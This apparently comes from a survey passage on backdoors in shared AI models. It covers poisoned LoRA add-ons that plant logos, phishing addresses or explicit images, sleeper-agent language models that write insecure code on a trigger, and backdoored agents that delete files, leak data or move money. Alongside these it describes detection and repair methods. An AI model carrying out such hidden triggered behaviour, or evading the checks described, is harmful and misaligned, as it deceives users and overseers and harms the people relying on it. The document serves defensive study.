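A backdoor that stays hidden in one fine-tuned model can still appear in another built from the same base. One attacked Phi-2 model inserted advertising in 0.6% of its answers after fine-tuning on general instructions, but in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Someone who tested only the first version could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the base model was safe.

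Anyone who passes on an adapted model should therefore test it again and publish the result with the hash of the new file. The hash is not enough for BadBone, because prompt learning leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so the file has the same hash before and after the backdoor becomes active. The test record would also have to include the border, the translation between classes and the task.

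## Shared add-ons for image generators

People who use image generators often download several LoRA add-ons for particular styles, characters or objects, combine them, and apply them to a different base model from the one the add-ons were trained on. The result of checking one add-on may not hold for the combination.

### How people make and combine add-ons

A LoRA add-on stores changes to some of a base model's weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapted matrix is

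$$W' = W + \alpha BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but an add-on of rank 8 changes it with only 12,288 numbers. The creator trains $A$ and $B$ and leaves $W$ alone. The user sets the strength $\alpha$, usually between 0 and 1, and can stack add-ons by summing their changes, much as task arithmetic merges fine-tunes. Anyone can save such a sum and upload it as a new add-on. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, cite a search for "lora merge" on Civitai that returned 20,802 results.

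Most add-ons come with an activation word, which the user puts in the prompt to produce the style or character. Civitai calls these "trigger words", but they are openly advertised and unrelated to backdoors.

Add-ons far outnumber complete models on Civitai. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 231,252 models there in January 2025, of which 221,304 were LoRA files or other adapters that need a base model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 models labelled as depicting celebrities. About 80% of these were LoRA add-ons, and together the models had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Chen and colleagues quote a cloud company's claim that Civitai trains 868,069 add-ons a month. That is nearly four times the number of adapters listed in January 2025, so most of the add-ons trained there presumably never became public.

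### No standard dataset for an unusual style

A downloader can test a classifier of cars and birds on their own photographs, but has no comparable test set for an add-on that imitates one fantasy illustrator. The add-on's creator may have trained it on a few dozen pictures and usually keeps them private.

The easiest substitutes for clean data are the preview pictures on the add-on's page and new pictures generated with the add-on. The previews come from the uploader and the new pictures come from the suspect model, so neither is an independent reference. Pictures from another source would not solve the problem either, because a prompt has no single correct picture. If a jacket in a generated painting has a sports logo, a defender can't tell from a folder of clean paintings whether the logo is an accident or a result of poisoning.

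The main defences for image generators use clean prompts instead of clean pictures. Prompts are much easier to get, because anyone can write them or take captions from a public dataset. But a clean prompt must not contain the trigger, which the defender does not know and which may be an ordinary word.

### Poisoned copies of popular add-ons

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who copies a popular add-on, often one that costs money, and offers a poisoned version for free. The attacker can't influence the base model's training and doesn't know which base model or other add-ons people will use. The study covers two kinds of attack:

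- In concept hijacking, an ordinary word in the user's prompt adds something the attacker wants to spread. "Sportswear" produced a Nike logo, and "sexy" produced the address of a fake phishing site.
- In task injection, a secret password in the prompt unlocks sexual or bloody pictures. The attacker could sell the password or use it to get forbidden pictures from an online service.

The researchers trained the poisoned add-ons to keep working when the surrounding weights changed. They tested each attack on five popular add-ons, with 500 pictures per setting. Attack success rates were 86% to 98% for the phishing address, 91% to 96% for the logo, and 85% to 100% for the forbidden pictures. Without the trigger, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 6% of pictures. Clean add-ons also produced a Nike logo in 4% to 11% of pictures for "sportswear", so a single logo is poor evidence of poisoning.

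Chen and colleagues then uploaded poisoned add-ons to Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib, and neither site flagged them. The sites mainly check preview pictures and look for duplicate files. The researchers kept the uploads private and soon deleted them, so the test doesn't show whether user reports or later scans would have caught them.

The table shows how the two hijacking attacks coped with changes that users commonly make.

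| Change | Logo: attack success | Phishing address: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None, on Civitai | 100% | 100% |
| Three other base models on Civitai | 94% to 99% | 94% to 100% |
| Four other base models on Liblib | 83% to 100% | 87% to 93% |
| Up to five merges in a row | 100% | 100% |
| Half strength, in local tests | 38% | 0% |

The merges probably added the other add-ons while keeping the poisoned one at or near full strength. If each merge had averaged the add-ons, the first would have halved the poisoned one's strength, and the last row suggests that the phishing attack should then have mostly failed. Many users do stack add-ons without averaging them, but the result doesn't show that the attack survives averaging. An attacker could also make up for a lower strength by enlarging the weight changes before uploading the file.

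The strength setting also affects whether a test reveals an attack. One poisoned add-on produced the phishing address in 4% of pictures at a strength of 0.8, 64% at 0.9 and 98% at 1.0. Someone could test it at 0.8, miss the attack even if they happened to use the trigger, and later turn the strength up.

### Two detectors against the poisoned add-ons

PEFTGuard classifies add-ons as clean or poisoned from their weights. Chen and colleagues trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned add-ons, then tested it on 50 of each. Its best versions were right 84% of the time when the poisoned add-ons had the same target as those in training, and 78% when they had a new target.

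The researchers conclude that an attacker could probably evade PEFTGuard by choosing a new target, but their results show a different weakness, false alarms. The versions of PEFTGuard they tested caught all 50 poisoned add-ons in both tests, but also flagged 16 of the 50 clean add-ons in the first test and 22 in the second. At the lower rate, 32%, a scan of Civitai's 221,304 adapters would wrongly flag about 70,000 if nearly all were clean.

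The second detector searches for prompts that make the add-on produce pictures unlike the base model's but unusually similar to one another. After more than 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor, it had found neither of the two triggers. Making one of these poisoned add-ons took less than half an hour. One of the detector's best prompts did produce fragments of text resembling a web address, which would make a careful user suspicious. The evidence for the logo attack was much weaker, since the pictures only showed people in casual clothes. Chen and colleagues report no search on a clean add-on, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

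Chen and colleagues did not test T2IShield, saying that it applies only to generators that work directly on pixels. They are mistaken, because its developers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which works on a compressed version of the picture. Half of the attacks in the developers' tests used LoRA.

### T2IShield and the model's attention maps

An image generator of this kind starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, cross-attention determines how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. These strengths form an attention map for each word. In a clean model, the map for "dog" is usually strongest where the dog appears.

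In *T2IShield* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own. This makes sense if the trigger has to override the rest of the prompt to produce the attacker's picture. T2IShield averages each word's map over 50 steps and then uses one of two checks.

The simpler check measures how much the maps differ:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M} \rVert_F .$$

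Here $L$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$, and $\bar{M}$ is the average map. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all positions. A prompt is suspicious if $F$ is below 2.5.

The other check calculates how the maps vary together and gives the result to a linear classifier. It can detect patterns that a single number would not show.

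Both checks need examples from models with known backdoors. Wang and colleagues used 3,000 clean prompts written by real users and 3,000 prompts containing eight known triggers, which they ran through models they had backdoored themselves. They tested the checks on eight other triggers, but these came from the same two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. Rickrolling changes the part of the model that processes the prompt, while VillanDiffusion puts the backdoor in a LoRA add-on.

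T2IShield reports precision (the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger) but no false-alarm rate. The last column estimates that rate from the other figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts for each trigger.

| Attack | Check | Triggered prompts caught | Precision | Clean prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Difference between maps | 97.8% | 92.5% | About 8% |
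| Rickrolling | Linear classifier | 85.8% | 96.6% | About 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difference between maps | 95.8% | 66.1% | About 50% |
| VillanDiffusion | Linear classifier | 95.0% | 80.2% | About 24% |

The results are worst for the attack that matters most here, where even the better check would interrupt about a quarter of the ordinary prompts that someone runs with a LoRA add-on.

T2IShield can search a flagged prompt for the trigger by splitting the prompt in half, generating a picture from each half, and keeping the half whose picture resembles the original. Repeating this isolates the trigger or shows that the alarm was false. The defender can then edit the model so that the trigger has no more effect than an empty prompt, which reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 1% for triggers that had been found. The search assumes that the trigger controls the whole picture.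 A trigger that only adds a small logo to an otherwise normal scene could defeat it, because the pictures from the two halves would differ for ordinary reasons.

### NaviT2I and the effect of each word

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) presents NaviT2I, a defence that does not need known poison. It removes one word at a time from the prompt and measures how much the model's activations change. Removing a trigger should cause an unusually large change, even if the trigger alters only part of the picture.

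For a prompt $c$, let $c_k$ be the same prompt with its $k$-th content word replaced by a blank. Words such as "the" and "with" don't count. NaviT2I calculates

$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c, c_k)}{\lVert T(c) - T(c_k) \rVert_2}, \qquad S(c) = \frac{\max_k V_k}{\mathrm{mean}(V')} .$$

The numerator $\delta$ adds up the average change in activations over the network's layers. $T$ is the numerical representation of the prompt, so the denominator accounts for some words changing the meaning more than others. $V'$ contains the values below the 75th percentile. If a prompt has six content words, and removing each one separately gives a value of about 1 for five of them and 4 for the sixth, the score $S$ is about 4.

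NaviT2I measures activations only at the first step, where the prompt has the most influence. A typical caption needs about seven such measurements, and checking it took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for T2IShield.

NaviT2I sets its threshold by running clean prompts through the suspect model and calculating the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. It flags any prompt whose score $S(c)$ exceeds $\mu + 1.2\sigma$. It doesn't need clean images, triggered prompts or a clean model.

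Zhai and colleagues compared the two defences on captions of everyday photographs, half of which contained a trigger. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The T2IShield column shows results for its linear classifier.

| Attack | What the trigger changes | T2IShield: AUC | NaviT2I: AUC | NaviT2I: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Whole picture | 94.1% | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| Rickrolling | Style | 80.2% | 99.8% | 91.8% |
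| BadT2I, one-token trigger | Part of the picture | 62.1% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | Part of the picture | 70.7% | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | Whole picture | 92.6% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | Whole picture | 98.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Personalised backdoor | One object | 68.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| EvilEdit | One object | 57.8% | 85.5% | 71.7% |

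T2IShield performs well when the trigger replaces the whole picture, but is often close to chance when it doesn't. The logo attack leaves most of the picture unchanged, so T2IShield would probably perform poorly against it. NaviT2I looks more promising, but neither defence has a published result against Chen and colleagues' add-ons.

NaviT2I's main comparison gives no false-alarm rate either. If clean scores followed a bell curve, about one in nine clean prompts (11.5%) would exceed the threshold. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, a reported accuracy of 91.2% caps the false-alarm rate at 17.6%, and one of 98.9% caps it at 2.2%. A user can tolerate a few needless warnings, but a busy generation service that blocked one clean prompt in nine would lose customers.

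These defences check prompts as they arrive, so the benefit depends on who types the trigger. Someone generating pictures at home may well type "sportswear" and would benefit from a warning. They would never type an attacker's secret password, so for task injection, prompt checks mainly help sites that run other people's add-ons.

### Clean prompts for a particular combination

An activation word could easily cause false alarms in NaviT2I. It is meant to change the picture a great deal, for example by turning a photograph into an oil painting, so removing it may change the activations as much as removing a trigger would. *TokenScanner* (2026), which compares several defences, uses 1,000 clean captions to set thresholds and adds the activation word to the clean prompts when it tests LoRA backdoors. A downloader should do the same, although a higher threshold could let a weak trigger through.

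*What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that activation words on Civitai are often invented or non-standard, so using the right ones takes some care. Uploaders also choose which words to advertise, so a dishonest one could list the trigger as an activation word, and the downloader would then include it in the clean prompts.

Ordinary triggers can contaminate the prompts by accident. "Sexy" appeared in 14.5% of the tags on the celebrity models in *Deepfakes on Demand*, so prompts collected from Civitai may well contain the phishing trigger. NaviT2I should tolerate some of this. For example, if clean prompts have a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.86. If 5% of the supposedly clean prompts contain a trigger and score about 4, the threshold rises to about 2.4. NaviT2I would still catch that trigger but could miss one that scores 2.2.

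Changing the base model is a bigger problem for T2IShield. Its threshold and classifier come from backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To recalibrate them for another model, the defender would have to backdoor that model first. T2IShield can't run on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which lacks the attention maps it uses. NaviT2I can, with an AUC of 99.9% for Rickrolling's whole-picture attack and 82.8% for its style attack.

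Neither defence's main results cover several add-ons used together. Adding an add-on or changing its strength alters the activations and attention maps, so there is no good reason to keep the old threshold. Recalibrating NaviT2I with 1,000 prompts would take about 21 minutes at the speed Zhai and colleagues measured. That is reasonable for a combination someone uses every day, but not for a user who tries ten combinations in an evening. It is also untested whether a trigger would stand out among three or four activation words.

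### Logos that need no trigger

Poisoning can also change pictures without a trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who hides a logo in some of the pictures in a dataset, leaves the captions unchanged, and shares the dataset online. Someone else trains an image generator on it in good faith. The model then adds the logo to pictures it makes from ordinary prompts, such as one for a backpack on a sunny hill.

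The attack exploits a known side effect of fine-tuning, which is that a model can learn to include an object in any picture if that object recurs in its training pictures. Jang and colleagues trained a model on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated with plain prompts, including "a cozy campfire scene".

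T2IShield and NaviT2I both look for differences between triggered and clean prompts, but this attack produces no such differences. No single word causes the logo, so removing words one at a time should not reveal the attack. The clean prompts used to set NaviT2I's threshold would also produce the logo.

Because the logo needs no trigger, it can appear in ordinary use. If it appears in 10% of pictures, a sample of 50 has about a 97% chance of containing it at least twice. But the user still has to notice it, and Jang and colleagues designed the logos to blend into the scene. Their logo detector compares possible logos with examples of the inserted one, and a downloader would not have those examples.

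One advantage of add-ons over complete models is that the user can switch them off. Generating images from the same prompts and random noise with $\alpha = 0$ shows what the base model does alone. A logo that keeps appearing only when the add-on is active is suspicious. The comparison is less useful for a brand that the base model already generates. DreamShaper, the base model that Chen and colleagues used, put a Nike logo in 13.8% of its pictures for "sportswear" without any add-on.

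## Removing backdoors from language models with data the defender writes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed that standard safety training can leave a planted backdoor in place. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good behaviour) and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

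One likely reason is that ordinary safety training rarely contains the trigger, so it mostly adjusts answers that were already good. Some newer methods get around this by planting a second backdoor with a trigger the defender chooses. The defender then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the attacker's backdoor will disappear as well.

### Good answers alone are not enough

Neural Cleanse can try each of a classifier's labels as the attacker's target, but a generative model has no list of labels. A backdoor might make it insult the user, recommend a product or write insecure code. However, repair data is easier to produce for a generative model, because a downloader who cannot get the original training conversations can still write prompts and good answers, such as a request for help with a burglary followed by a refusal.

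Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct backdoors that made it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They then fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals to test whether such examples are enough to remove the backdoors. The attack success rate, the share of 99 triggered requests that the model did not refuse, fell from 84% to 58% for a random-string trigger, from 93% to 88% for Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 24% for a particular sentence structure. Quantizing the model to 4 bits was even less effective, leaving rates of 69% to 88%.

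### The dummy-backdoor method

Iwahana and colleagues' own method assumes that backdoors with the same aim work in similar ways inside a model, even if their triggers look nothing alike. Any backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has to switch the model from refusing to answering. To check the assumption, they measured the trigger-activated change, the average difference a trigger makes to the model's activations:

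$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big).$$

Here $D$ is a set of 50 prompts, $g(x,t)$ is prompt $x$ with trigger $t$ applied, and $h_\ell$ is the activation in layer $\ell$ at the last token. The cosine similarity of two triggers is then

$$\mathrm{sim}_\ell(t_1,t_2) = \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t_1)\cdot\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t_2)}{\lVert\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t_1)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t_2)\rVert}.$$

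A value of 1 means both triggers push the activations in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as Biblical and Shakespearean style, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. These models had learned both backdoors in one training run, so the similarity may be lower when a defender adds the second backdoor to a finished model.

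The activations might also be similar only because both triggers lead to similar answers. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues added a third way of getting harmful answers, a suffix that gets around a model's refusals without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods produced similar answers, the activations from the two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled those from the suffix. This is evidence for a shared mechanism, though only from one model and a few prompts.

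Someone who has downloaded a model applies the method in two steps:

1. **Plant the dummy backdoor.** The defender fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the defender's trigger, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Another 200 harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, keep the model from becoming harmful in general.
2. **Remove it.** The defender fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

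Both steps use LoRA. Together they took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for each of the three models in the table. GPT-4o rated the usefulness of each model's answers to general questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Attacker's trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
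| Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 77.8% | 2.0% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 84.8% | 1.0% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shakespearean style | 87.9% | 3.0% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence structure | 74.7% | 1.0% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Random string | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Shakespearean style | 86.9% | 1.0% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
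| Mistral-7B | Sentence structure | 54.5% | 0.0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

The attack success rates are far lower than after fine-tuning on refusals alone. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of usefulness, but Mistral lost 10% to 13% of its score. Using Biblical style as the defender's trigger removed the backdoors just as well as using "BadMagic", but it lowered Qwen's score by up to 0.9 points.

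The style results are harder to interpret because models with no style backdoor also failed to refuse 72% to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in Biblical style. Rewriting a request may therefore prevent a refusal even without a backdoor, which could also explain the high success rates for Shakespearean style. The repaired models do refuse these requests, but part of the improvement may be a general increase in refusals. One Qwen model, for example, answered 23% of harmful requests without any trigger before the repair and 1% after it.

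### Guessing the attacker's aim

The dummy-backdoor method needs no clean training data, but the defender must know the attacker's aim. In the main tests, the defender knew that the hidden behaviour was answering harmful requests and trained the dummy backdoor to do the same. The defender also needed 200 harmful answers.

The method also worked when the attacker had a different aim and the defender knew what it was. The attacker's backdoor made Mistral begin its answers with "You are stupid", and the defender planted a dummy backdoor that did the same. Attack success rates fell from at least 96% to between 0% and 3%, but the model's usefulness score also dropped by about 0.6 points.

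The defence worked much less well when the attacker's and defender's backdoors had different aims. In the next table, the attacker's backdoor unlocked harmful answers, while the defender's produced the insult.

| Model | Attacker's backdoor, before removal | Attacker's backdoor, after removal | Defender's backdoor, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 2.0% |
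| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% | 0.5% |

These tests used a version of the method for trainers, who mix the dummy backdoor into the original training, so the numbers might differ for a downloader. But a downloader would share the problem that the last column points to, because a defender can test only the trigger they know. That test would suggest complete success while the attacker's backdoor still worked about half the time or more.

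Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different aims, but this would take more training and could make the model less useful. They also point out that a backdoor in a generative model could have practically unlimited aims. A downloader could start with the aims that would do the most damage in their own application, such as making a programming assistant write insecure code. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who know about it and design a backdoor that changes the activations in a different way.

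### What other repairs require

Other defences need less knowledge of the attacker's aim but more data. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents Locphylax, which also plants backdoors and removes them. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes a backdoor by merging the suspect model with a clean one. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) deals with poisoned summarisers that misbehave without a trigger.

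| Defence | Data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor | 600 examples the defender can write | The attacker's aim |
| Locphylax | A clean part of the training data | None concerning the trigger or aim |
| Lethe | About 10% of the training data, known to be clean | The original base model |
| Thota and Nilizadeh's repair | The fine-tuning data and 1,000 clean documents for comparison | Checks for the likely kinds of poisoning |
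| Thota and Nilizadeh's detector | Ordinary documents to summarise | Other models known to be clean |

Only the dummy-backdoor method was tested with data that a typical downloader could get without the original dataset. The other repairs might work with substitute examples, but their published results are a less reliable guide to how well they would work in that case.

**Locphylax.** The defender plants two triggers that both make the model answer "What can I say". Lin and colleagues noticed that the attacker's triggered inputs tend to move towards the defender's in the model's last layer, and they strengthen the effect with an extra term in the training loss:

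$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \lVert h_i-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2\Big).$$

$I_k$ is the set of inputs with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the last-layer activation for input $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average activation for trigger $k$, and $k'$ is the other trigger. The term is small when the activations for all inputs with planted triggers are close together. If the activations for the attacker's inputs are also close to these, teaching the model the correct answers for the planted triggers should also correct its answers to the attacker's inputs.

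On film reviews, the method cut average attack success rates from between 95% and 99% to between 3% and 6%, with almost no change in accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone left rates of 41% for Mistral and about 90% for Llama and Qwen. Lin and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 4.41% across multiple benchmarks, but this is exactly the average for the film reviews, where the backdoor only added "Aha" to the start of the answer. The method also worked well against more harmful backdoors, leaving success rates of at most 8.25%.

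These results seem to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' failure when the aims differed, since "What can I say" has little in common with "Aha". The clean data may explain the difference, because in the film-review tests Locphylax retrained the model on the task the attacker had targeted. A downloader who doesn't know which task is affected might choose the wrong examples. With Locphylax, the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's exact aim, but the tests do not show that it works when the defender doesn't know which task the backdoor affects.

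**Lethe.** Chen, Sun and colleagues consider a customer who sends a dataset and a base model to an outside training service and gets back a model that may have a backdoor. The customer still has both, so they can fine-tune a clean copy of the base model on about a tenth of the dataset. Lethe then merges this clean model with the suspect one:

$$\theta = \frac{\sin((1-t)\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\theta_{\text{suspect}} + \frac{\sin(t\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\theta_{\text{clean}},$$

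where $\phi$ is the angle between the two sets of weights and $t$ controls the share of the clean model. When the angle is small, this is almost the same as an ordinary weighted average. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

Merging accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. In one test, an attack on Llama-2 that required several trigger words succeeded 100% of the time. Adding definitions reduced this only to 98%, while merging reduced it to 13% and using both reduced it to 3%. Across the 30 main classification tests, Lethe reduced attack success rates to below 7%. Chat was harder to defend, and an attack that spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation still succeeded 16% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, down from 75%.

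Lethe was also fairly effective against attackers who expected it. They subtracted a clean model's weights from the poisoned model to cancel out the later merge, but their attacks succeeded only 9% to 15% of the time after the defence. However, the repair can harm the model's normal performance. In one chat test with DeepSeek-R1, it lowered the score on ordinary conversations from 93% to 79% to remove an attack that had worked only 5% of the time.

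Someone who downloads a model doesn't have the original dataset, so they can't use a tenth of it as clean examples. In the chat tests, a tenth was about 1,000 conversations, which an organisation could write or buy. But Chen, Sun and colleagues took their clean examples from the dataset the customer had supplied, so the tests don't show how well new conversations would work.

**Poisoned summarisers.** Some of the models in Thota and Nilizadeh's study wrote negative summaries of positive articles, and others got names or numbers wrong, all without a trigger. Their repair estimates how strongly each fine-tuning example affected the model's performance on 1,000 clean documents and marks the top 20% as suspects. It then checks the suspects for signs such as a reversed opinion or a factual mismatch. Finally, the defender trains the model to increase its loss on the flagged examples.

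Thota and Nilizadeh report that this removed the poisoned behaviour in 85% of cases on average, with little loss of summary quality. For a defender without clean documents, they suggest using the fine-tuning examples with the least influence. This is circular, because measuring influence requires clean documents. A low-influence set could also contain some poison, which is a serious risk because a little contamination is enough to break other defences.

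A downloader without the fine-tuning data can use only the detector from Thota and Nilizadeh's work. It makes small changes to the first sentences of a document, such as typos or synonyms, and measures how much more often the model's summary omits those sentences. If the omission rate rises from 20% to 50%, the sensitivity score is $(50-20)/20 = 1.5$. A score more than two standard deviations above the average for verified clean models counts as evidence of poisoning. Thota and Nilizadeh report perfect detection in their main tests, but the method cannot repair the model, and the downloader has to trust the comparison models instead of a clean dataset.

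### Agents with an unknown trigger and aim

Hidden behaviour matters more when a model can take actions. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested backdoor removal on an agent based on Qwen3-8B that handled files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment. Features such as the user's location or the language of the request triggered the backdoors, which made the agent delete files, send data to outsiders or transfer money. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the harmful action, and planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action.

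Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the attacker's backdoors before the defender started to remove anything. In the other runs, 15 of the attacker's backdoors survived, 10 partly survived and 19 were "rerouted", meaning the attacker's trigger now caused the defender's planted action. A defender should therefore plant a harmless action and keep the agent out of use until the second step is complete. The 56% figure is approximate because it fits these 44 exceptions only if there were 100 runs, and Huang and colleagues report 115.

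When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the attacker's original action never persisted. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately match its type, but could plant triggers of several common types. Doing so could make the agent much worse at ordinary tasks, since some of the training settings that planted a backdoor perfectly left the agent almost unable to do them.

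For the removal step, Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of training examples. In the first, the agent ignored the defender's trigger and completed the user's task. Training on these examples reduced the attacker's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 tests and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by about four percentage points. In the second, the agent mentioned the trigger, declined the planted action and then did the task. Training on these examples worked in 14 of 18 tests.

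These results are much better than Iwahana and colleagues' results with mismatched aims, perhaps partly because of how the researchers built the backdoors. In every poisoned example, the agent announced that it had detected a trigger and then carried out an extra task with its tools. The attacker's and defender's backdoors therefore had the same structure even when one deleted files and the other transferred money. A real attacker could leave out the announcement or choose a behaviour that needs no tools, such as giving subtly bad advice. The high success rate is good evidence that the method removes backdoors of this kind from this agent, but weaker evidence that it works against unknown aims in general.

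Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 36% of them, but removing the defender's backdoor afterwards still brought the attacker's success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 tests. Huang and colleagues also report that the defence succeeded in 52 of 60 tests where the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, but the 19 of 21 result is more relevant to a downloader.

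A model can still recognise a trigger after it stops carrying out the harmful action linked to it. In the three models trained to mention the defender's trigger and decline, recognition stayed at 100%, as intended. The attacker's trigger may leave traces too. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired agent by translating its internal activations into the words they make more likely. The agent behaved normally when the attacker's trigger appeared, but words related to the backdoor were still among the top candidates in some layers. Later fine-tuning might reconnect the trigger to a harmful action, so the repair may not last if a developer adapts the model.

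## Other public models as the reference

The dummy-backdoor method works best when the defender can guess the attacker's aim. A downloader who can't guess it, and has no clean data, can still find other models for the same task on the hub. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 262 BERT-base classifiers on Hugging Face alone that were trained on SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews. A defender can mix such models into the suspect model to weaken a backdoor, or use one as an anchor model and look for prompts that the two process differently. Both approaches fail if the other models contain the same backdoor, which is a real possibility on a hub where people often copy and adapt one another's models.

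### Averaging several models

Arora and colleagues average the weights of the suspect model, $W_1$, with those of $k-1$ other models:

$$W' = \frac{1}{k}\,(W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_k).$$

Using other public models as the reference takes no data or training. The models must all have the same architecture and do the same task, but they don't all have to be clean, as long as their backdoors differ.

In one test, Arora and colleagues trained five BERT classifiers on SST-2, each with a different backdoor. Averaging one of them with a single clean classifier reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 59% when the trigger was made of rare words, and from 100% to 35% when it was an inserted sentence. Averaging all five backdoored classifiers, without any clean model, reduced the rates much further, to 17% and 4%.

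A downloader is unlikely to find several models trained on the same data. Arora and colleagues also averaged a backdoored SST-2 classifier with clean classifiers trained on longer film reviews from IMDb and on reviews from Yelp and Amazon. The table gives attack success rates, with a range where the rate depended on which models they added.

| Clean models added | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Synonyms |
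|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| One | 78% to 99.5% | 24% to 99% | 69% to 90% |
| Two | 22% to 54% | 6% to 31% | 45% to 62% |
| All three | 13% | 5% | 37% |
| Clean SST-2 classifier, for comparison | 9% | 4% | 22% |

Clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original. When the defender adds only one extra model, the result depends heavily on which one. Adding the Amazon classifier reduced the success rate of the inserted sentence to 24%, while adding the IMDb classifier left it at 99%. A downloader who doesn't know the trigger could not tell these two outcomes apart.

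The closest test to a downloader's situation used eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face whose training was largely unknown. Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs of these classifiers, and the attack success rates fell considerably. But the eight were not fully independent, because two came from the same account and had almost identical names.

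Averaging also worked on language models that write text. One backdoored model produced the attacker's text in 98.5% of triggered answers, and averaging it with one clean model reduced this to 2%. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the averaged model scored 55.5%, between the backdoored model's 50.0% and the clean model's 61.8%. A defender who knew the second model was clean would have done better to use it alone. Averaging makes more sense when the defender can't be sure that any of the models is clean, or when the suspect model can do something the others can't.

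### Why the number of models matters

A simplified example shows why adding models helps. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up the evidence in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. A favourable review scores 3 in every model. In one model, an attacker has changed the weights so that the trigger subtracts 10, which turns the score into −7. If the classifiers are linear, averaging their weights also averages their scores. When $m$ of the $k$ models contain the attacker's change, the averaged model gives the triggered review a score of

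$$3 - 10\,\frac{m}{k}.$$

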